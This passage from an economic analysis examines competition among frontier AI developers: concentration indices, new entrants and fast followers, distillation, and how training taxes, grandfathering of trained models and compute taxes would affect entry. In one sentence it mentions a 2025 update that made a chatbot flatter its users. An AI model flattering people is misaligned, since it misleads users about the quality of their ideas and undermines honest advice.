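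Economists call this learning from rivals a spillover. Senyuta and Zigic, in *Managing Spillovers*, added spillovers to Sutton's theory and found that the floor under concentration falls as spillovers grow, and disappears when they are large enough. *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure* (Anderson and Sheldon, 2011) concludes that when firms license technology to one another for payment, as they do in agricultural biotechnology, concentration falls but the floor remains. The number of developers AI can support therefore depends a good deal on how easily followers can learn from leaders without paying them. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that OpenAI and Google had already stopped publishing the size and design of their best models, which makes learning harder.

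The kind of tax matters more to a follower than to a leader. A 25 percent training tax would cost the follower in the example about $160 million. A licence fee of $2 billion would take almost all its profit if the fee also applied to models near the frontier.

But a market full of fast followers can still have few frontier developers. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the leading edge and do not predict many more. In their scenario for 2045, the world economy is about six times its present size, and there are still four leading AI companies, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue and a profit margin of about 1 percent. They disagree with Narechania mostly about prices and profits. Their view on the number of companies training the most capable models is close to Sutton's.

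### User data and the value of market power

The data advantage Narechania describes is a network effect, in which a product improves as more people use it. Strong network effects, like those of social networks, can lead to a single winner. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI has such strong effects, because developers no longer improve their models mainly by feeding them more text from people. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on how many good problems and practice environments a company's engineers can build. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made its chatbot flatter people.

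Korinek and Vipra had already judged that network effects are much weaker in AI than on platforms, so there is little dispute on this point. But they stressed that users tend to stay with the service they know, which protects a leader regardless of how valuable its data is. Reinforcement learning also replaces one advantage of size with another, because practice environments and the computing power to train in them are sunk costs that a company can raise to outdo its rivals. This change makes a single winner less likely, but it doesn't make it any cheaper to stay among the leaders.

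Goldstein and Salib also argue that different AI models suit different people. Some customers prefer Claude's manner or code, others prefer ChatGPT, and many may be willing to pay for both. Such differences let a market support more firms than the simplified economic model allows, because that model assumes customers care only about quality per dollar. The survey comparisons in which users only slightly preferred one leading AI model over another seem to conflict with this argument, but an average preference near 50 percent can hide strong preferences in opposite directions.

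Their last argument is that some market power is useful. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from what they invent. Four frontier firms that earn high profits for a few months, until followers catch up, may be close to the ideal. Goldstein and Salib would therefore do nothing about concentration in AI models for now.

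This reasoning counts faster progress as a benefit. A government considering a corrective tax believes that some of that progress imposes risks on others, so it sees strong incentives to push the frontier as part of the problem. Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to the argument for slowing AI down to reduce existential risk, but they treat it as separate from market power. That separation makes sense when asking whether customers pay too much, but not when evaluating a tax that affects both the number of developers and how fast they advance.

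### What current concentration indices measure

Published measures make the market for AI models look much less concentrated than a market of four firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected Herfindahl-Hirschman indices for each stage of the industry. American competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by an index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same index.

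| Index | What it counts | Value | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage, July 2026 | Activity on the OpenRouter platform | 1,149 | 9 |
| Model production, 2025 | Models released by each developer | About 490 | 20 |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | Revenue of cloud companies | 1,410 | 7 |
| Model production by country, January to July 2026 | Models released by developers in each country | 5,539 | 2 |

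The production index is low because it counts every model in the sample once, whether it cost $5 million or $1 billion and whether or not anyone uses it. Akimitsu calls all 164 models in the 2025 sample frontier models, but far fewer than that can have been at or very near the highest capability at the time.

The usage index gives more weight to popular models, and the largest provider had 19 percent of activity. Akimitsu counts small providers as if each had almost no share, so the true index for OpenRouter is somewhat higher. But OpenRouter lets software developers switch between many companies' models, so its customers are probably less attached to one provider than most, and it does not cover people who subscribe to ChatGPT directly. Usage also differs from revenue, because a cheap model can handle a large share of requests and earn a small share of the money. Chinese open-weight models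 had about 66 percent of activity on the platform in July 2026.

The cloud index is based on revenue, but it covers all cloud computing, including websites and company databases. Three companies have 63 percent of that market. The index measures concentration among companies that rent out computers, not among those that train models on them.

An index of spending on AI models can look very different. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those shares give an index of at least 2,470. But Microsoft was selling services built on OpenAI's models, and counting its sales as OpenAI's raises the minimum to 4,810. The market has changed a great deal since then, but the figures show how much an index depends on whether sales are credited to the seller or the maker of the model.

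None of these indices measures the number of frontier developers. In the fast-follower example, the follower's entry reduces the index from 2,500 to about 2,060 while the number of leaders stays at four. With a dozen followers, it could easily drop below 1,800. The usage index is therefore compatible with either four or eight frontier companies.

The country index is more directly relevant to taxes. It has risen from 2,977 in 2023 as the United States and China have come to account for nearly all the models in the sample, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68. An American tax on training by American developers would have covered about two in five of that year's models.

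## Who has entered frontier AI since 2023

A new company can reach the frontier by training a model as capable as the best available, or it can be a fast follower and reach a level the leaders passed some months earlier. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one new company, Elon Musk's xAI, has clearly reached the frontier, and about half a dozen have become fast followers. The two kinds of entry require very different amounts of money, so the same tax can have a large effect on one and little on the other.

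### The rising cost of a frontier model

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated 5 November). Cost grows more slowly because chips improve. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, so a fivefold increase in computing power would raise the cost about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

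An older, lower estimate comes from Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), who found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The newer figure of 3.5 has no margin of error.

Neither figure is much use for judging 2026, because the leading developers do not publish the size of their best models. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released this year. As of July 2026, the largest training run it could estimate was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 24 times the estimate for GPT-4. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, one finished in March 2026 would have used 125 times as much compute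 as GPT-4. Either the leaders have trained much larger models without disclosing their size, or growth has slowed.

Known costs show the same gap. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is about a doubling every year, well below 3.5-fold annual growth.

The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The final runs' share was 12 percent at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers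 that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Developers also pay to serve their customers, and their total costs have grown very fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company that wants to join the leaders has to pay for years of research as well as a single training run.

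### Entrants and exits

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released at different times. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

xAI reached the top of this index about two years after Musk founded it. Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 overtook it by almost 3 points a month later, although Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5. So xAI seems to have got there by spending heavily, with less efficient methods than its rivals.

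xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and goes by the name SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five frontier developers at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI came fifth, with the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of OpenAI's 1.74 million. The other four (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta) were all building large models before GPT-4 appeared. SpaceX has since started to rent out some of its capacity, and its customers include Anthropic and Google.

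The table lists the main new companies and three that gave up an independent attempt. The gaps in the last column are in index points, measured against the best model available when the company released its own.

| Company | Founded | Main source of money and computing power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and outside investors; its own data centres in Memphis | At the frontier in July 2025 |
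| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already owned thousands of AI chips | Follower: V3.2 was 7 points behind in December 2025 |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent and venture capital | Follower: Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind in April 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | A spin-off from Tsinghua University; Chinese state funds and technology firms; a stock-market listing in 2026 | Follower: GLM-5.1 was 8 points behind in April 2026 |
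| Xiaomi | 2010; first MiMo model in 2025 | Its own sales of phones, appliances and cars | Follower with open-weight models |
| Mistral | 2023 | Venture capital, then the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML | Follower: in April 2024, Mixtral 8x22B was 5 points below the GPT-4 of March 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | About $3 billion from investors by April 2025; chips from Google | Planned to release no product before superintelligence |
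| Thinking Machines | 2025 | $2 billion from investors in 2025, including Nvidia | Its first product helped customers adapt other developers' open models |
| Reflection | 2024 | $2 billion in 2025, in a round led by Nvidia | Announced in 2025 that it would build open-weight frontier models |
| Inflection | 2022 | $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and several billionaires | Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
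| Adept | 2022 | About $400 million of venture capital | Amazon hired its chief executive and other founders in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | $150 million of venture capital in 2023 | Google hired its founders in August 2024 |

None of the three companies at the bottom of the table went bankrupt. Each time, a large technology company hired the people who led the work and paid to license the technology, and the remaining business turned to something cheaper than training frontier models. Inflection's departure is the most telling because it came nine months after the company had raised more than ten times the reported cost of training GPT-4.

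Well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind founded Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection, and few start-ups have ever raised as much money as early. But the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 is about what Anthropic spent on computing in one month of the third quarter of 2026.

### How far behind the followers are

Most of the followers publish their models as open weights, so the gap between open and closed models is a reasonable guide to how far the followers are behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that this gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. It measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

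Under this test, an open model can score slightly lower and still count as having caught up. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI adds that it may be understating the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

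The gap in hacking skills had narrowed by mid-2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on short hacking exercises and on simulated attacks on whole networks. It performed like the best closed models from four months earlier on the short exercises, and like one released almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities and leaves open whether followers will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

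Newer evidence suggests that the narrowing may not last. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months on Epoch's index of hacking skills, based on the later GLM-5.3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a closed model released six months earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at hacking when it was released, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

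### How followers keep up

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above Grok 4, with about 1/86 as much computing power. It scored less than 2 points below GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier and used about 11 times as much computing power.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could achieve results like this. They could invent better methods, but the leaders can pay more for the best researchers and have far more chips for experiments, and many of the most important methods have come from Google and OpenAI. Companies with less computing power can also copy ideas. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several developers built their own within months, some with much less computing power. Copying still takes time, because a follower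 has to work out what the leader did and then train a model, while the leader continues its own work. Leaders can copy followers too, which is especially easy when a follower publishes its model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, is the method that helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. Smaller copies are less capable. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a copy of nearly the same size scored 62.1 percent, and a much smaller copy scored 33.8 percent.

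Open weights also help followers directly, because one company can start from another's published model. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an aiproem newsletter that relies on unnamed people in the industry, describes Chinese developers building on DeepSeek's models and closing the rest of the gap with further training. If that account is right, several followers depend on DeepSeek's spending.

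Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably make up for a several-fold shortfall in computing power, but not a tenfold one. Leading developers can partly block it by offering their best models only to selected customers. Chinese developers also face American export controls on chips, although trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Their sales do not yet pay for catching up, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

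Companies that trail the leaders can still take business from them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, leaves open how much of the market such "good enough" models will take. Cheap competition can hold down the leaders' prices, but it does not add to the number of companies training the most capable models.

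### A training tax and ordinary cost growth

Suppose a government taxes spending on training at 25 percent. If the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of k each year, a run t years from now will cost kᵗ times as much as one today. The tax therefore raises the bill by as much as ordinary growth does in the time it takes kᵗ to reach 1.25, which is

t = ln(1.25) / ln(k).

With Epoch AI's latest value of 3.5 for k, t is 0.18 years, or about two months. Lower estimates of cost growth make the tax look only slightly larger.

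| Estimate of growth in training cost | k | Growth equal to a 25% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3.5 | 2.1 months |
| Fattorini and colleagues, since 2016 | 2.4 | 3.1 months |
| Known runs from GPT-4 to July 2026, from Poleg's figure | 2.0 | 3.9 months |

Even a 100 percent tax would equal less than seven months of growth at the latest rate. The delay would not build up from year to year, because a constant tax rate raises every year's bill by the same proportion.

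A 25 percent tax would shut out a company that has just enough money for a frontier training run today and no prospect of raising more, but rising costs would shut it out within about two months anyway. The tax makes a lasting difference only to a company whose budget keeps pace with the cost of a frontier run but always falls slightly short of covering the tax as well. Such companies may exist, but the calculation cannot show how many. It also treats the tax like any other cost, although spending 25 percent more on training produces a better model and paying a tax does not. Developers might respond to the tax by training smaller models, as they do in the simplified version of Sutton's theory.

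The effect also depends on what the tax covers. If it applied only to final training runs, it would have added about 2.4 percent to OpenAI's research computing bill for 2024 and about 5.7 percent to MiniMax's. A follower that skips experiments by copying others spends a larger share of its money on the final run, so a tax on final runs could burden followers more than leaders. The evidence is thin, since the share Zhipu spent on final runs was close to OpenAI's.

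A compute threshold would remove most of that burden. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was above that threshold in 2023, while Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were below it. A tax with the same threshold would have applied to companies trying to reach the frontier, but not to the developers of these two follower models.

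A licence fee without a threshold would be much harder on them. A fee of $50 million a year is 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but about 35 percent of what MiniMax spent in the year to September 2025.

### Whether the record says anything about ordinary start-ups

Hardly any of these entrants were ordinary start-ups. Musk could finance xAI on a scale that no normal venture fund could match. DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, Moonshot had Alibaba, Zhipu had state funds and Xiaomi had its own profits. The American start-ups raised billions because investors already knew their founders. Their success in raising money is therefore weak evidence of whether a talented but unknown team could do the same, with or without a tax.

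The objection is correct about the frontier, where there is no such team on record. But it also weakens the claim that a moderate training tax would keep ordinary start-ups out, because the cost of computing already does. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. A tax could still affect companies with a few billion dollars, such as Mistral or Safe Superintelligence, and wealthy backers who are deciding whether another attempt is worth the money. A backer with strategic or political motives may go ahead anyway, and the tax may not reach a company financed by a foreign state.

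Ordinary start-ups have a better chance as followers. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, which is a large sum, but venture investors regularly provide that much.

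## Exempting models that are already trained

A tax on new training does not apply to models that established companies have already trained, even if the law contains no explicit exemption. This has the same effect as grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from a new rule or tax.

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) studies a wider group of rules that set stricter standards for later entrants. Such rules are common in American law because it is usually cheaper to add pollution controls to a new plant than to an old one, and because it seems unfair to change the terms for someone who has already built. Established companies can also lobby for an exemption, while the owners of unbuilt plants are harder to organise. The fairness argument is reasonably strong for AI, since a developer cannot go back and train a smaller model.

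### How rules for new plants keep old ones running

Suppose a machine costs M, and its yearly maintenance bill starts at zero and grows by c each year. Its owner scraps it after T years, when the bill reaches what the machine earns in a year, so yearly earnings equal cT. If competition leaves owners with no profit beyond the cost of the machine, and interest is ignored, total earnings minus total maintenance equal M:

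cT² − cT²/2 = M, so T = √(2M/c).

A power station costs $1 billion to build and earns $100 million a year before maintenance. Its maintenance bill grows by $5 million a year, so its owner retires it after 20 years, when maintenance takes up all the earnings. If a new rule requires controls that add 25 percent to the cost of new stations only, nobody builds one until yearly earnings rise to about $112 million. Owners of existing stations also earn the higher amount without having paid for the controls, so their stations become more valuable and they keep them for about 22.4 years instead of 20.

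If new stations are much cleaner than old ones, the delay can increase total pollution. The economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated this effect for the American car-emission standards of 1981, which applied only to new cars. According to Stavins, the standards cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, and drivers kept older, dirtier cars longer. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990 carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15 percent below. Stavins expects such increases to last longer for assets that wear out slowly, such as power stations.

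### The evidence from coal plants

Since the late 1970s, the US Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme has in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. Existing plants are exempt unless they make a "major modification". A scrubber can cost 30 percent as much as the plant itself, so the burden on a new plant is similar to that of a 25 percent training tax.

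Lawmakers in 1977 expected boilers to last about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active that year were still running in 2018 (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, *Still your grandfather's boiler*, 2022). In the published version, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) compare exempt boilers with regulated ones, accounting for each state's own sulphur rules. They estimate that the exemption made a boiler 60 percent less likely to retire in a given year, added about 1,150 operating hours a year, and caused up to $2.5 billion a year in damage from sulphur dioxide. An older study that Stavins cites found that regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. The evidence that exemptions keep old plants running longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase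 pollution.

The exemption could also discourage owners from improving old plants, since a large upgrade might end it. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, tested this on 329 coal plants, using the years 1998 to 2002, when the government threatened and then sued several utilities over past upgrades. They compared plants without scrubbers, which stood to lose their exemption, with plants that already had scrubbers and so had little to lose.

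In a sample without the plants that joined sulphur trading early, the plants at risk cut capital spending by 6.1 percent relative to the others. That estimate uses state electricity demand to correct for the fact that a plant's output and its spending affect each other, and without the correction the effect was not statistically significant. Fuel efficiency did not measurably fall. The published article, Bushnell and Wolfram's *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), also reports less capital investment, and it finds no discernible effect on emissions.

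### How quickly the exemption loses its value in AI

An AI model doesn't wear out, but it loses customers when better models appear, often within months. By the estimates already given for chip prices and training methods, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A developer that waits for falling costs to cancel a 25 percent tax has to wait about two months, while the owner of the power station in the example above keeps it for an extra 2.4 years.

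The delay may also reduce harm rather than increase it. Gruenspecht's result holds only if new units are cleaner than old ones, but a new frontier model is usually more capable, as the jump in hacking skills in April 2026 showed. If the danger comes from capability, the tax is meant to delay the next model. Delay could still increase harm from everyday misuse, because a newer model may have better safeguards than the one it replaces.

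The more serious problem for entry is that an old model can help its owner build the next one. Developers usually pre-train a base model in a large run on text and other data, then improve it with reinforcement learning and other further training. DeepSeek, for instance, built its reasoning model R1 on V3, a base model it had already released. An old model can also generate artificial training data for a new one, or serve as the teacher in distillation. An exempt model may therefore save its owner money and tax even after it is obsolete as a product.

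### An exempt base model against a taxed one

Suppose a competitive model needs a base that costs $1 billion and another $1 billion of further training. An established developer trained its base before the tax began, but an entrant must pay for both stages. The table compares their bills under a 25 percent tax.

| Rule | Established developer pays | Entrant pays | Entrant's extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|
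| No tax | $1bn | $2bn | 0 |
| Tax on all new training | $1.25bn | $2.5bn | $250m |
| Tax on new models only, with further work on an old base exempt | $1bn | $2.5bn | $500m |
| Tax on all new training, with the old base taxed once its owner builds on it | $1.5bn | $2.5bn | 0 |

The entrant is $1 billion behind even without a tax because it has no base yet. The tax adds between nothing and $500 million to that gap, before counting the higher return that an entrant's investors expect. The old base has also become more valuable, because an entrant would now pay up to $1.25 billion for an equally good one instead of $1 billion.

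The advantage shrinks when the established developer has to replace its base model. If the next one costs $2 billion to train from scratch and data generated by the old model saves a tenth of that, the developer avoids $50 million of tax. In the previous round, when its base model cost half as much, it avoided $250 million. The saving would be larger if old models could contribute more to training new ones, and it would continue into later generations.

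Open weights can remove much of the entrant's disadvantage. If the entrant can download a base model as good as its rival's, it pays $1.25 billion for taxed further training, the same as the established developer. If the free base is some months behind and needs $300 million of additional training, the entrant pays $1.625 billion, or $375 million more than its rival. Only $75 million of that difference is tax.

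This route depends on developers continuing to publish good base models. A base model trained abroad will be untaxed even if it is published after the tax begins, so an American tax would encourage American entrants to build on Chinese models. Building on published models reduces the number of large training runs, which helps if each run is dangerous. But it suits followers better than companies that want to lead, since everyone else can download the same base.

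### How EU law treats earlier models

The European Union has already decided how to treat older models, though under safety and transparency rules instead of a tax. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2026. Older high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

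A two-year limit is longer than most frontier models stay on the market, so the definition of "the same model" matters more than the deadline. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), which the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, argued that every model built on an exempt one should share the exemption. A company that adapts another developer's model cannot document how that model was made if the original developer never had to document it.

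According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the Commission's draft guidelines would have treated a model changed by its own provider as a new model if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. The final version dropped this rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, explains that anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run is now part of that model's life cycle. But as the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reads the rules, a third party that significantly changes an older model seems to have had to comply for the modified model from August 2025.

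The difference is small while the duties are mostly documentation and testing, and the third party is responsible only for its own changes. It would be much larger if a tax used the same definitions, because established developers could improve their old base models tax-free while entrants would pay tax on everything, as in the third row of the table.

### Ways to narrow the gap

A usage tax avoids the problem because it taxes replies from old and new models equally. Stavins makes a similar comparison between fuel-economy standards, which affect only new cars, and a petrol tax, which also encourages drivers to give up old ones. But a usage tax does not charge for the danger of training.

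A government could instead charge a yearly fee on each model a company offers, in proportion to the compute used to train it. The established developer in the example would then pay for its old base as well. The fee cannot undo the risk of a past training run, but it makes sense if a model stays dangerous while it exists because somebody might steal or misuse it. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of older models may already leave gaps in their summaries of training data if they justify them, and a tax office might find similar gaps in compute records. The fee would also not work for open weights, which the original developer cannot recall.

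Counting later training towards the base, as in the last row of the table, removes the entrant's extra tax without taxing models that nobody develops further. It raises the same difficulty as the rules for coal plants, where owners and regulators argued for decades over what counted as a major modification. If the base became taxable once further training exceeded a third of its original compute, many developers would stop just below that threshold. They might also put off safety training, as some plant owners put off upgrades. The rule could exempt safety training, but a tax office would then have to tell it apart from capability training. Distillation and artificial data are even harder to count, because the new model need not contain any part of the old one.

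Setting an end date for the exemption is simpler. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. But an end date does little about what a developer builds from the old model before then.

### The rush before a tax begins

Announcing a training tax's starting date well in advance lets companies plan, but it also encourages them to train before that date. A developer planning a $1 billion run can avoid $250 million of tax by finishing early. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper so quickly, though, that hurrying saves money only for runs planned for about the first two months after the tax begins. The window is longer if having the model sooner brings in extra revenue, or if progress slows. If chip prices were the only thing still improving, it would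 be almost seven months.

A developer could also make its last untaxed training run larger than it otherwise would, to get a model it can build on for longer. Established companies have the chips and money to do this at short notice, while an entrant may still be raising funds. Companies that rush to train before the tax begins may cut back on testing, which could be dangerous.

Firms react before a rule is enforced against them, though not always for the worse. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, found that coal plants with a greater risk of being sued under New Source Review cut emissions by about 10 percent just before the lawsuits. Developers who expect a training tax, by contrast, have a reason to train more before it starts.

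Raising the tax gradually would remove most of the reason to train early. If the rate rose by one percentage point a month until it reached 25 percent, training a month earlier would save at most 1 percent of the budget, while waiting a month would cut the cost of the same ability by about 11 percent. An established developer that had trained its base model a year before the entrant would have a tax advantage of $120 million on a $1 billion model, down from $250 million. The drawback is that large training runs would be taxed at a reduced rate for two years.

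Alternatively, a government could apply the full tax to every run that finishes after the day of the announcement. Nobody would have time to rush a run to avoid the tax, but an entrant halfway through its first run would face a bill its investors had not planned for. Exempting runs already under way would spare that entrant but encourage companies to start runs as soon as they heard rumours of a tax.

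## Cloud ownership and who bears a compute tax

The training taxes in the earlier examples fall directly on developers. Most American proposals of 2026 would instead tax the data centres where developers train and run their models. A developer that rents computing power would pay only the part of the tax that the data centre's owner passes on in rent, and a developer that owns its data centres may pay nothing.

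### How buyers and sellers share a tax

The incidence of a tax is who bears it after prices adjust. It depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price, not on which of them is legally required to pay the tax. Economists measure this response as an elasticity. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which sellers cut the amount they offer when they receive 1 percent less. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when they pay 1 percent more.

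Suppose a 10 percent tax raises the price buyers pay by x percent, so that sellers receive 10 − x percent less. Buyers and sellers must still trade the same amount, so the two cuts are equal:

e_d × x = e_s × (10 − x), which gives x/10 = e_s/(e_s + e_d).

This fraction is the buyers' share of the tax in a competitive market. The formula is exact only for very small taxes, but it is close enough for a 10 percent tax.

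The owners of a finished data centre have already paid for the chips and will rent them out at almost any price above the cost of electricity and staff. New data centres take years to build. The supply of computing power is therefore inelastic at first and becomes more elastic over time. The table shows how this affects who bears a 10 percent tax, using illustrative supply elasticities and a demand elasticity of 1.

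| Elasticity of supply | Buyers' share of the tax | Price developers pay | What owners receive | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (soon after the tax begins) | 9% | +0.9% | −9.1% | −0.9% |
| 1 (some new capacity planned) | 50% | +5% | −5% | −5% |
| 4 (after several years) | 80% | +8% | −2% | −8% |

In the first row, the tax hardly raises a developer's costs, so it does little to keep new developers out. It also hardly reduces the use of computing power, so it would raise money without lowering risk.

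Chip makers could bear part of the tax too, because cloud companies will pay less for chips that earn them less. The most concentrated suppliers are further up the chain. Akimitsu reports that one company does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need and that three companies make essentially all of their high-bandwidth memory. If those suppliers cannot expand, a worldwide tax would fall largely on them and on the chip makers, but an American tax would not, because the chip makers could sell the same chips to data centres in other countries.

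The formula assumes that no seller can influence the price. In the earlier example of five competing firms, a tax of 3 per unit raised the price by 2.5. A monopolist in the same market would raise it by only 1.5, although under some other patterns of demand it would raise the price by more than the tax. At present, scarcity matters more than market power. A cloud company that already rents out everything at the highest price customers will pay cannot pass on any of the tax, but a chip maker that keeps its price low and has a waiting list can pass on all of it, because customers on the list will pay more.

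Developers would bear most of a tax on training alone. A cloud company can usually rent the same chips to someone who wants to run models for customers instead, so the supply of chips for training is fairly elastic even when the total number is fixed. The tax would move some chips from training to running models, as a government worried about training would want, but it would also be harder on entrants than a tax on all computing power.

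### Renting from a rival

A tax on sales of computing power misses any capacity that a company uses itself. When Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no sale to tax. Critics of turnover taxes, which apply to the full value of every sale between businesses, made the same objection long before AI. A company that spun its own yarn and wove its own cloth paid the tax once, while separate spinners and weavers paid it twice, so the tax encouraged them to merge. West Germany had a tax of this kind until 1968, when it changed to a value-added tax, which lets each business deduct the tax already included in its purchases.

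Suppose one company owns 100 blocks of computing capacity, uses some to develop its own models and rents the rest to a rival that owns none. An additional block is worth $150 million a year to either developer, minus $1 million for each block that developer already uses. Without a tax, each uses 50 blocks and the annual rent is $100 million per block.

Now add a 10 percent tax on rent. If the owner keeps q blocks, the last one is worth 150 − q to the owner and 50 + q to the rival. The owner receives the rival's payment divided by 1.1, so it keeps blocks until

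150 − q = (50 + q)/1.1, which gives q ≈ 54.8.

The rival now has 45.2 blocks, almost a tenth fewer than before, and pays $104.8 million for each, of which the owner receives $95.2 million. The total is still 100 blocks, but the tax has moved some computing power from the developer that rents to the developer that owns.

This advantage remains however buyers and sellers share the tax. Even if owners bore all of it and the rival paid the same rent as before, the owner would give up less by using a block itself than the rival would pay to rent it. The difference is always 10 percent.

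The example assumes that the owner will rent to its rival at the market price. The owner might instead refuse, or charge more to weaken the rival, which economists call foreclosure. Competition between cloud companies limits this, but a rental tax gives every company that both rents out computers and develops models another reason to keep its capacity for its own use.

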